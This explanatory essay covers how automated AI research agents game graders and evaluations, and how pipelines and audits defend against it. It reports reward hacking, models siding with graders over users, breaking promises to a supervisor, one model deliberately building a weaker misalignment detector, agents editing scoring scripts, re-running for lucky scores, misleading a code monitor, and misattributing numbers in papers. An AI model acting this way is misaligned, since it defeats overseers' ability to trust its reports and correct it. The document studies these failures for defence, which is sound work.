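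These rules remove some easy ways to impress a judge. But the rubric grades only the plan, so a high score doesn't show that the experiment would work. A model trained this way could get better at planning experiments, at writing plans that sound thorough, or at both. Telling these apart requires a measure that wasn't used in training. Experts could compare plans from before and after training without knowing which is which. Carrying out both sets of plans would be a better test.

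Training becomes less predictable when the model rates its own answers. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project that trained a 2-billion-parameter model on its own ratings, mostly using questions about the model itself. The 60 runs started from the same model but produced models that behaved very differently. One learned to announce that it had produced a complete draft worth full marks. The training did not directly reward the model for giving high ratings, but it made highly rated answers more common. A research model trained on its own reviews of its papers would be in a similar loop, although a larger model with a detailed rubric might behave quite differently.

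*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested four kinds of flawed training task, including one with a proxy metric and one with self-evaluation. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

If a monitor penalises the shortcuts it finds but has systematic blind spots, training favours the shortcuts it misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) found that with such a monitor, neither penalising flagged attempts nor leaving them out of the training data stopped models from learning to reward-hack.

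Cloud's alternative restricts the updates from flagged attempts to a separate set of added weights, which the developer later removes. The monitor does not affect the reward, so the model does not learn to evade it. Removing the added weights reduced or stopped the unintended behaviour and kept the improvement on the intended tasks. Most of these tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The approach seems promising for research that is hard to supervise, because its judges also have systematic weaknesses.

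### Models that follow the grader

A rating is also weak evidence of why a model behaved well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests passed with a judge's score. An agent trying to help the user and an agent trying to please the grader could write the same program and get the same reward. Whether training produces the first or the second depends partly on how likely each was beforehand, as with prior probabilities in Bayesian reasoning.

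*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these tendencies apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model doesn't necessarily reward-hack, since it may behave well whenever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. A model can also reward-hack out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader.

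The team made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy tended to use the style that graders preferred in its documents, the model was following graders' preferences rather than users'.

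The team gave the two parties opposing preferences because, in early experiments where the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. The team also avoided stating the preferences directly in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Results changed much less in comparisons that did not involve the grader.

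The team then tested a more serious conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without the tool. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards completing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
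| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested it only under those conditions would have concluded that training had improved it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* gives good evidence that its method measures what it is supposed to. The team trained three models, one each to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. According to OpenAI's summary, the gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for an ordinary open model and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The gap changed much less for a second model that had learned reward hacking less strongly.

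It's less clear how general the trend is. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from programming, and the tested versions were not the finished product. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. That was a small course project, and the two models' training may differ in ways that matter, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models follow their graders.

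Højmark and colleagues also cite results from Anthropic's newer models. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some whose prompts did not mention grading. This is only indirect evidence of reward-seeking, because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

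*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which the model follows the grader.

A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose training consists of 200 updates, and whenever a strategy earns extra reward, the update multiplies its odds by 1.1. A trick that works on only one kind of task starts with odds of 1 to 100 relative to ordinary behaviour. Reward-seeking works on every kind of task but starts with odds of 1 to a million.

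If all 200 updates use the same kind of task, the odds of the trick and of reward-seeking grow by the same factor, and the trick remains 10,000 times as common. If the updates are spread evenly over 20 kinds of task, only ten reinforce each trick, and its odds grow by a factor of 2.6. Reward-seeking comes to dominate because all 200 updates reinforce it, increasing its odds by a factor of about 190 million. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking learned on one kind of task carries over completely to the others, which may well be false for real models.

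In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking can similarly dominate even when it starts out rarer, if the training is varied enough. But the model shows only what follows from its assumptions.

Apollo Research and its collaborators checked their framework on several models and training pipelines. These checks support the framework's account of how traits spread, but they don't directly test the prediction about variety. To do that, researchers could train some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, using the same amount of computing, and compare how strongly each copy follows the grader. The o3 results don't settle the question because they compare earlier and later stages of training, not narrower and broader training.

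If the prediction is right, training a research agent on more fields and rubrics would weaken tricks that work in only one field, but it could also strengthen the agent's habit of working out what the judge scores highly.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

Training that rewards shortcuts can also lead to misconduct that was never rewarded. In a study from November 2025, Anthropic examined a model that had learned to reward-hack. The Decoder reports that when the model was asked to write some of the study's own code, it deliberately built a less effective detector of misalignment. Further training on human feedback only partly corrected the model, which then appeared aligned in conversation but remained misaligned in programming.

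Strict instructions not to hack made models more likely to sabotage and lie, according to The Decoder. This may be because a model rewarded for taking a forbidden shortcut learns to disregard instructions more generally. Developers can instead tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

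### How far this applies to research agents

Neither the o3 study nor Anthropic's was designed to test how models do science. Their results are most relevant to the programming that makes up a large part of machine-learning research, and are weaker evidence about how an agent would choose a research question or interpret an ambiguous result.

Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to find out. They could teach one copy of an agent that graders prefer clean positive results while the scientists it works for want every null result reported, and teach another copy the reverse. They could then give both copies the same data and compare their reports.

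Designers who use a model trained by another developer also get the habits it learned in that training. Anthropic found that a model's good behaviour in conversation was a poor guide to its behaviour in programming, which is another reason to test a model on the kind of work it will do.

A developer that trains an agent on research ratings can keep the earlier version and test both versions on new tasks that weren't used in training and whose results can be measured. If the new version gets much higher ratings than the earlier one but no better measured results, it has probably learned more about what the judge rates highly than about how to do research.

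## Keeping test data and scoring out of the agents' reach

Released research code often gives an agent several ways to raise a score without improving the result. *Automating ML for Science* describes a pilot in which agents received the papers, code and data for 12 scientific machine-learning tasks and had to beat the published results. On five tasks, they seriously gamed the evaluation by scoring only a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose settings, changing the scoring script or writing the final outputs into their code. The repositories often lacked fixed data splits or a clearly defined metric, so agents could game the evaluation without bad intent.

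For the full study, the researchers repaired the data splits, hid the test set and gave the scoring and auditing to separate agents. The auditing agent flagged no runs on any of the 25 tasks. A lax auditor could also have flagged nothing, but auditors based on three companies' models flagged every known case of cheating in the pilot. The researchers made several changes at once, so the study can't show which one mattered most.

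A designer can build similar protection into a pipeline in this order:

1. Put the test data and the scoring program where the agents can't read or change them.
2. Divide the data into a search set that guides the agents, a selection set for choosing among their best methods, and a final test set.
3. Score every method on several different tests, and combine the results so that no single test can carry the score.
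4. Require that the method does not damage other abilities.
5. Freeze a description of each method before anyone sees its score.
6. Finish on data that nobody has used to select anything.

Mistakes in the early steps are hard to undo. Once an agent has seen the test answers, no later step can make that test independent again.

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), followed all six steps. Claude agents searched for ways to train ten "alignment failures" out of small open models. The failures included deception (knowingly making false statements) and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief). Public benchmarks exist for all ten, so the agents could work to improve a measured score.

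### How the harness works

The harness, which is the software around the agents, ran a separate search for each failure:

1. Four Claude agents survey the literature and write a shared guide to earlier methods.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel. Each reads the guide and the leaderboard, chooses a method and writes a short paper describing it.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and checks that the method uses no benchmark data and no training data from a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
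4. The agent's program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator loads the trained model, runs the tests and returns the scores.
6. The agent posts the result and the code to a shared forum, then starts on its next method in a fresh session.

A search ended after 48 hours or when the scores stopped improving. By then the agents had usually tried between 120 and 220 methods.

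The agents submit a trained model, so they never handle the test questions or calculate their own scores. The held-out data belong to a separate user account, and the agents' account has no permission to read them. The monitor approves one exact version of the code, and the evaluator scores only that version. The agents do know which benchmarks make up the search score and how the untrained model did on each, much as human researchers would.

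File permissions couldn't fully protect the benchmark data, because the benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web. Enforcing the rule against using that data therefore depended on a monitor that read the code. Isolation can also have gaps that nobody anticipates. Askarbekuly and colleagues found agents reading other runs' work through a shared code history.

### Search, selection and final test

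Three to five benchmarks guided each search. Scores on a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, then determined which of the leading methods were tested further. The final test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns, and a judge model grades the conversation.

Selection needs its own data because choosing the top scorer makes its score less trustworthy. The best method from a long search already has an inflated score on the search set. If the ten leading methods are then compared on a selection set, the winner's score on that set may still be up to about 1.5 standard errors too high. Only a test set used for neither choice gives an unbiased result. Chen and colleagues took care to report held-out results for the method with the best search score, not for the one that scored best on the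 held-out benchmark.

A good held-out test measures the same problem using different material. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the held-out benchmark tested for the same problem in agents that use tools. For power seeking and privacy violation, the researchers held back part of a benchmark and used the rest to guide the search. This is weaker evidence because both parts share a format and any quirks in the grading.

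The final test also showed how much a high search score was worth. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. These are their Petri scores, from 1 to 10, where lower is safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
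| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the bottom method had a slightly positive search score but left the model worse than without training. Four methods on each of two failures are too few to show that the gains stop at the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains may continue slowly, or that models this small can't become much safer.

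Petri could serve as the final test only because nobody had optimised against it. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. But that search used Petri as its score, so the 65% is probably inflated, as search scores usually are.

### The closed fraction and the geometric mean

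Benchmarks have different starting points, so the study converts each result into a closed fraction, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model scores 60% and a perfect score is 100%, a method that raises the score to 80% closes half the gap. A method that makes the model worse gets a negative value for this measure.

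The search score is the geometric mean of these fractions. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product. Suppose one method does very well on two tests and almost nothing on the third, while another does moderately well on all three:

| Method | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 90% | 1% | 60% | 20% |
| Broad | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

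The narrow method scores higher on the ordinary average, but the broad method scores higher on the geometric mean. If the narrow method had made no progress on the third test, its geometric mean would be zero.

The drawback is that noise on the test with the lowest score has a large effect on the total. If luck raised the narrow method's third result from 1% to 3%, its total would rise from 20% to 29%. The test with the lowest score should therefore have plenty of examples.

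With many tests, at least one zero is almost unavoidable, and a single zero makes an ordinary geometric mean zero. When the researchers scored ten problems at once on larger models, they took the geometric mean over only the problems that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. This keeps one zero from erasing the whole score, but it also means that a small improvement can lower the score. A method that closes 50% of the gap on nine problems and none of it on the tenth scores 45%. If it also closed 0.1% of the gap on the tenth, its score would fall to about 27%.

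Chen and colleagues also tested searching with only one benchmark. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out one. On two other benchmarks from the usual search set, it did much worse, closing 2% of the gap on one and widening it by 12% on the other. Someone who had checked only the held-out benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the method worked in general.

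A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model, gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a different benchmark, and every team raised its score on that benchmark. On the benchmarks a team had not used, its winning method changed scores by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Checking for damage to other abilities

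A model that refuses every request would do very well on a jailbreak benchmark. The study therefore also tested each trained model on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and rejected the method if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

This is a weak requirement. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. For the winning methods, the score for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops on all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's summary overstates the result by saying that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues say more accurately that the check rules out a collapse.

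A better rule would be to choose the largest acceptable loss and pass a method only if the data rule out a larger one. Measuring the difference between two models to within 3 points takes about 2,000 questions, or fewer if one compares their answers question by question.

The designer also has to identify the easiest way to raise the main score and test for it directly. When the agents worked on ten problems at once, the researchers added a check for refusing harmless requests. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48% but failed this check because it refused too much. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6%. Of the 73 rejected methods in that run, 69 failed the refusal check.

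The winner's estimated rate of unnecessary refusals was higher than the original model's, and it passed only because the confidence interval reached down exactly to the limit. A long search will tend to find methods like this, because the check is noisy and some methods pass by luck. The winner should therefore go through the same checks again on new questions.

### Descriptions frozen before results

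Before training begins, each agent writes a short paper, without results, that explains the method, why it should work, how it relates to at least five earlier papers, and what data and settings it uses. The harness locks the paper and later publishes it with the score, so the agent can't invent a new explanation for an unexpected success. The monitor also rejects papers that leave out any detail needed to repeat the run.

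Freezing the descriptions does not prevent post-hoc selection, because someone could still report only the best of, say, 150 frozen papers. The designer should also write down beforehand how the pipeline will choose the winner and which comparisons it will report, and should publish the number of methods tried.

Another check is whether a fresh agent can reproduce a result from a short description of the method. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* gave a fresh agent the training data and a summary of at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). The original agents could read the validation data and had been told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points in their searches, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The fresh agent failed to match the original result at every one of those 38 points, but at only 6 of the other 64. The short summary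 left out the memorised answers, and the fresh agent could not recover them without the validation data.

### What the August 2026 study found

On the search benchmarks, the agents' best methods closed the largest share of the gap for reward hacking (96%), deception (82%) and prompt injection (79%), and the smallest for sycophancy (26%). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the Petri audits showed improvement for almost every failure and conversation length.

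The percentages are probably too high because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, as Chen and colleagues point out. The held-out and Petri results are better evidence that the methods work, but they don't give corrected percentages.

The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best agent method, found after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and could not revise them, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The scoring rule also made it hard for first attempts to score well. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

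The size of the agents' lead depends on the comparison. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%. But the agents' average is taken over the winners of long searches, while the human average is taken over single attempts. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human idea, which is a much smaller lead.

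Most of the agents' methods came from the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This isn't a problem if the established method is the best one, but the agents tried too few alternatives to show that it is.

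In two further runs, the researchers accepted only methods that a judge model rated as sufficiently novel. On sycophancy, this raised the best search score from 23% to 34%, but in the Petri audit the new winner did worse than the winner without the novelty requirement and barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the search score stayed at 41% while the Petri result improved greatly. The search score did not show which winner was safer in either case.

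### Lucky re-runs and other cheating

After the searches, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code (some did both). Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

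The true number may be higher, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Later models may not reveal them, which would make their cheating harder to catch this way.

A designer can remove the advantage of re-running a method without having to detect re-runs. If the evaluator keeps the highest of five scores for the same method, the expected result is about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. If it averages all the scores instead, a re-run makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't raise the expected score. The evaluator should also choose the random seeds, or an agent could change the seed and present the same method as a new one.

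### Why repeated use wears out a test

Each score reveals a little about the test data, so keeping the data secret is not enough. How much damage this does depends on whether the agent uses earlier scores to choose its next method.

Suppose someone fixes $k$ methods in advance and then tests them all on the same $n$ examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

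$$P(\text{any error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 2,000 questions and 95% confidence, this bound allows an error of up to 3.0 percentage points for one method, 4.7 for 150 and 5.7 for 10,000. Testing many methods therefore adds little to the possible error, provided that nobody chooses them in response to the scores. Small tests are much less reliable. The benchmarks in Anthropic's study had about 200 examples each, which raises the bound for 150 methods to almost 15 points.

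The bound no longer holds when later methods depend on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. An agent submits 150 random sets of answers to a test of 2,000 yes/no questions. It keeps the roughly half that score above 50%, then gives each question the most common answer among them. Each set it keeps is right on only about 50.9% of the questions, but the majority vote combines these small advantages and scores about 56%. On new questions, the agent would still be right half the time. The test score is therefore off by 6 points, more than the 4.7 that the bound allows for methods fixed in advance.

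In general, the error from such an attack grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas for fixed methods it grows only with $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$. An agent can cause some of the same damage unintentionally, because each time it keeps a change because the score went up and then builds on it, it may be adding another chance gain to its score.

Limiting the number of submissions barely helped in the weak-to-strong study. Two methods from 2015 limit what each answer reveals instead.

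### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout. It built on *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which had started the formal study of the problem. The agent can use the training data freely, but it can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm:

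1. The agent submits a method.
2. The algorithm compares the method's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the algorithm returns the training score. The agent learns only that the method has not overfitted noticeably.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
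5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the agent can't work out the held-out score by testing where the answer changes.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on random data with 10,000 held-out examples. The analyst chose the 500 variables that seemed most related to the answer in the training data and also agreed with the held-out data, then combined them into one classifier. On the same held-out data, the classifier appeared more than 63% accurate, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the algorithm's tolerance of the true accuracy.

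The mathematical guarantee is much less practical than the demonstration. Suppose a designer wants errors below 5 points for 150 methods, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Using the constants in the proof, the designer would need about 58 million held-out examples, whereas a fresh test for every method would need only about 260,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings. A designer who also uses looser settings is relying on the experiment rather than the proof.

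*The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that Thresholdout's budget, the number of bad hypotheses it can handle, grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. Thresholdout also needs a score that is an average over individual examples, so it wouldn't work for a single overall verdict on a paper.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so the agent learns almost nothing about the test data from most submissions. With a margin of 5 points, the reported score can improve at most about 20 times, however many methods the agent tries.

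The researchers ran the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard and on the Ladder, using 4,000 hidden answers. The ordinary leaderboard soon reported scores that were much too good, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as expected from luck alone. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle, and the ranking hardly changed. That competition had already shown little overfitting, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when it isn't needed.

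The Ladder gives accurate information only about the best method so far, and it does not register real improvements smaller than the margin. Its guarantee is also loose for small tests. With 2,000 questions, 150 submissions and a margin of 5 points, the guarantee allows an error of about 28 points.

An agent with several accounts can learn more than the Ladder is designed to reveal. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of agents that share their results should therefore count as one account with one running best score.

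*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tested a stricter version in which Claude agents were told only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw the full scores. This suggests that designers can withhold exact scores with little loss in performance, at least on ordinary machine-learning tasks.

The strict version also has a more useful guarantee, because the designer limits both the number of submissions and the number of improvements. With 5,000 test examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the possible error is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other source of information about the test, so it fails if the underlying model saw the test questions during its original training.

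Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder can detect when a test measures the wrong thing. The shortcuts on mathematics problems in the weak-to-strong study worked just as well on new problems, so they would have scored well even on a perfectly protected held-out set. Catching such shortcuts requires a final test of a different kind or someone who reads the code.

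## Checking a finished paper against its code and logs

A well-protected test makes a score more trustworthy, but the paper that reports the score can still misdescribe how the agent got it. To check the description, someone has to look at the records of the runs.

### Four faults that a paper can hide

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for faults of this kind. The task was to find a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. A rule might require, for example, exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The researchers invented the task so that it could not have been in any model's training data. They also controlled all the data, which let them design a separate test for each fault.

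They tested whether each system would choose favourable benchmarks by offering it 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random names and asking it to pick four. The systems could not see the difficulty, but they saw a "best published accuracy" for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five groups when it saw these figures, and 18% when it did not. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list.

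Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches the training or tuning of a method. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method without leakage could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither The AI Scientist nor Agent Laboratory seems to have used the test data for training or tuning. But The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs because it had made up its own dataset or used only part of the supplied one. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither of those two papers mentioned it.

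Metric misuse means choosing a measure because it makes the result look better. To test for it, the researchers gave the systems two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one came out lower. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When they listed one measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where the other looked better. The AI Scientist replaced both measures with others, such as training loss, in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the setting. Luo and colleagues interpret this as unreliability rather than manipulation.

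Post-hoc selection was the clearest fault. Each system has a component that compares finished experiments and picks the most promising one. The researchers gave this component five experiments that were ranked the same way by their training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. A component that ignored test results would have made the same choices as before. But The AI Scientist picked the experiment with the best training and validation results 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the one with the worst 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best training and validation results 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%.

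Both systems date from early 2025 and ran on models far behind the current ones, so these rates are weak evidence of how often today's agents make the same mistakes. The post-hoc selection depends less on the models' ability, because both systems show the test results to the component that chooses between experiments, and a better model could still use them.

### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the faults. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half of which had it, so random guessing would be right half the time. They gave an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a list of things to check for that fault and had it answer yes or no.

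| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70% | 27% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. The journal version, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), added a fifth fault, undisclosed changes to the dataset. In that version, accuracy rose from 54% to 82%.

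Checking the paper alone fails because the paper leaves out the evidence. An auditor can detect post-hoc selection by comparing the reported result with all the others in the log, and leakage by reading the code that splits the data. The researchers had to plant the cases of leakage and metric misuse because neither occurred naturally, and planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

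These accuracies also come from samples in which half the projects are faulty. Suppose only 10 of 100 papers have leaked data. The auditor in the table would catch about eight of them, but it would also flag about 20 of the 90 sound papers, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. A flag from such an auditor is a good reason to look at the code, but it isn't enough to reject the paper.

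### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* finds that invented results are less common than another kind of error, at least in the papers that agents wrote for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. The study took 256 numbers from 18 of these papers and looked for the source of each one in the agent's files. Of these numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not.

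Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, metric or experiment. The other six had no source in the files, though the agent may have computed some of them without saving them. After correcting for how the researchers chose the sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed.

Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, a single run's result as an average over several, or the baseline's result as the new method's. One paper gave a cost multiplier of 1.57, but that number appeared in the files only as the seconds a step had taken. The benchmark's judge found similar errors in the descriptions of the work. For example, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320. The judge almost never found results written directly into the code.

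This pattern looks more like careless record-keeping than fraud, but it can still cause drift. If an agent is more likely to notice and correct misplaced numbers that hurt its result than ones that help, the remaining errors will tend to favour the agent. *Beyond fabrication* did not measure whether the errors favoured the agents.

### Matching a number to its source

Automatically searching the agent's files for each reported number catches few errors. In the labelled samples, a simple search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It misses misattributed numbers because they do appear in the files. It also accepted 88% of numbers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong by changing their last digits, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere.

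The checker in *Beyond fabrication* therefore also tests whether the number appears in the right context:

1. It extracts each number from the paper with the words around it, or with the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value. It ignores the paper's own text, the code and large dumps of raw data.
3. It scores how well the words attached to each entry match the words around the claim.
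4. It repeats the scoring for ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for a reported 0.8749.
5. It certifies the claim only if the best match scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy.

If $C$ is the set of informative words around the claim and $E$ the set attached to the entry, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

A claim with nine such words and an entry with six, three of them shared, would score $3/(\sqrt{12} \times \sqrt{9}) \approx 0.29$.

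In one paper, an agent reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. A result file listed 0.87487 as "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the claim. In another paper, the reported result was 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify the claim. The human annotators agreed with both decisions.

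The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims, and 78 of those (92%) had a proper source. The trade-off for this precision is low coverage, since the checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper from the benchmark. An uncertified number needs a closer look but is probably not false, as the annotators traced 80 of the 126 uncertified claims to a proper source. Some of these failed because their sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the match, and others because the right entry had an uninformative name.

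Given the same evidence, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised about 95% of the traceable claims, while the checker recognised about half. However, the model also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, compared with seven for the checker. Among claims that the researchers had not used to tune any of the methods, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. It therefore makes sense to run the checker first, have a language model sort the remaining claims, and give the doubtful ones to a person.

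### A second judge passed twice as many papers

The choice of judge also affects how many papers pass an audit. The official judge for *Into the Unknown* was GPT-6 Astra. *Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and rubric. Opus passed 12 on research integrity, while Astra had passed six. Seven papers passed only with Opus, and one passed only with Astra.

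Each judge was consistent when it graded the same paper more than once, so repeated grading by one judge would not have revealed the disagreement between them. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and those with open weights) in the same order. The second judge was most lenient with agents from Anthropic, its own company. It may favour them, but the difference between groups could easily be chance. The two judges also ran in different software, and nobody checked which one was right in the disputed cases.

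A pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used and how it was set up. If a pipeline changes its judge and twice as many papers pass, the research may not have improved. Someone who has to change judges can first have the old and new judges grade the same papers.

A judge may also miss problems by checking too few numbers. The official judge checked only two or three conditions per paper on where its numbers came from. It gave papers by the agent running Claude Opus 5.5 an average integrity score of 93%, about the same as for one of OpenAI's agents. But the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in the Claude agent's papers, compared with 63% for the OpenAI agent. The researchers hypothesize that the Claude agent got its headline numbers right and was less careful with the others, but they did not label enough of its numbers to test this.

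### Records that an auditor can search

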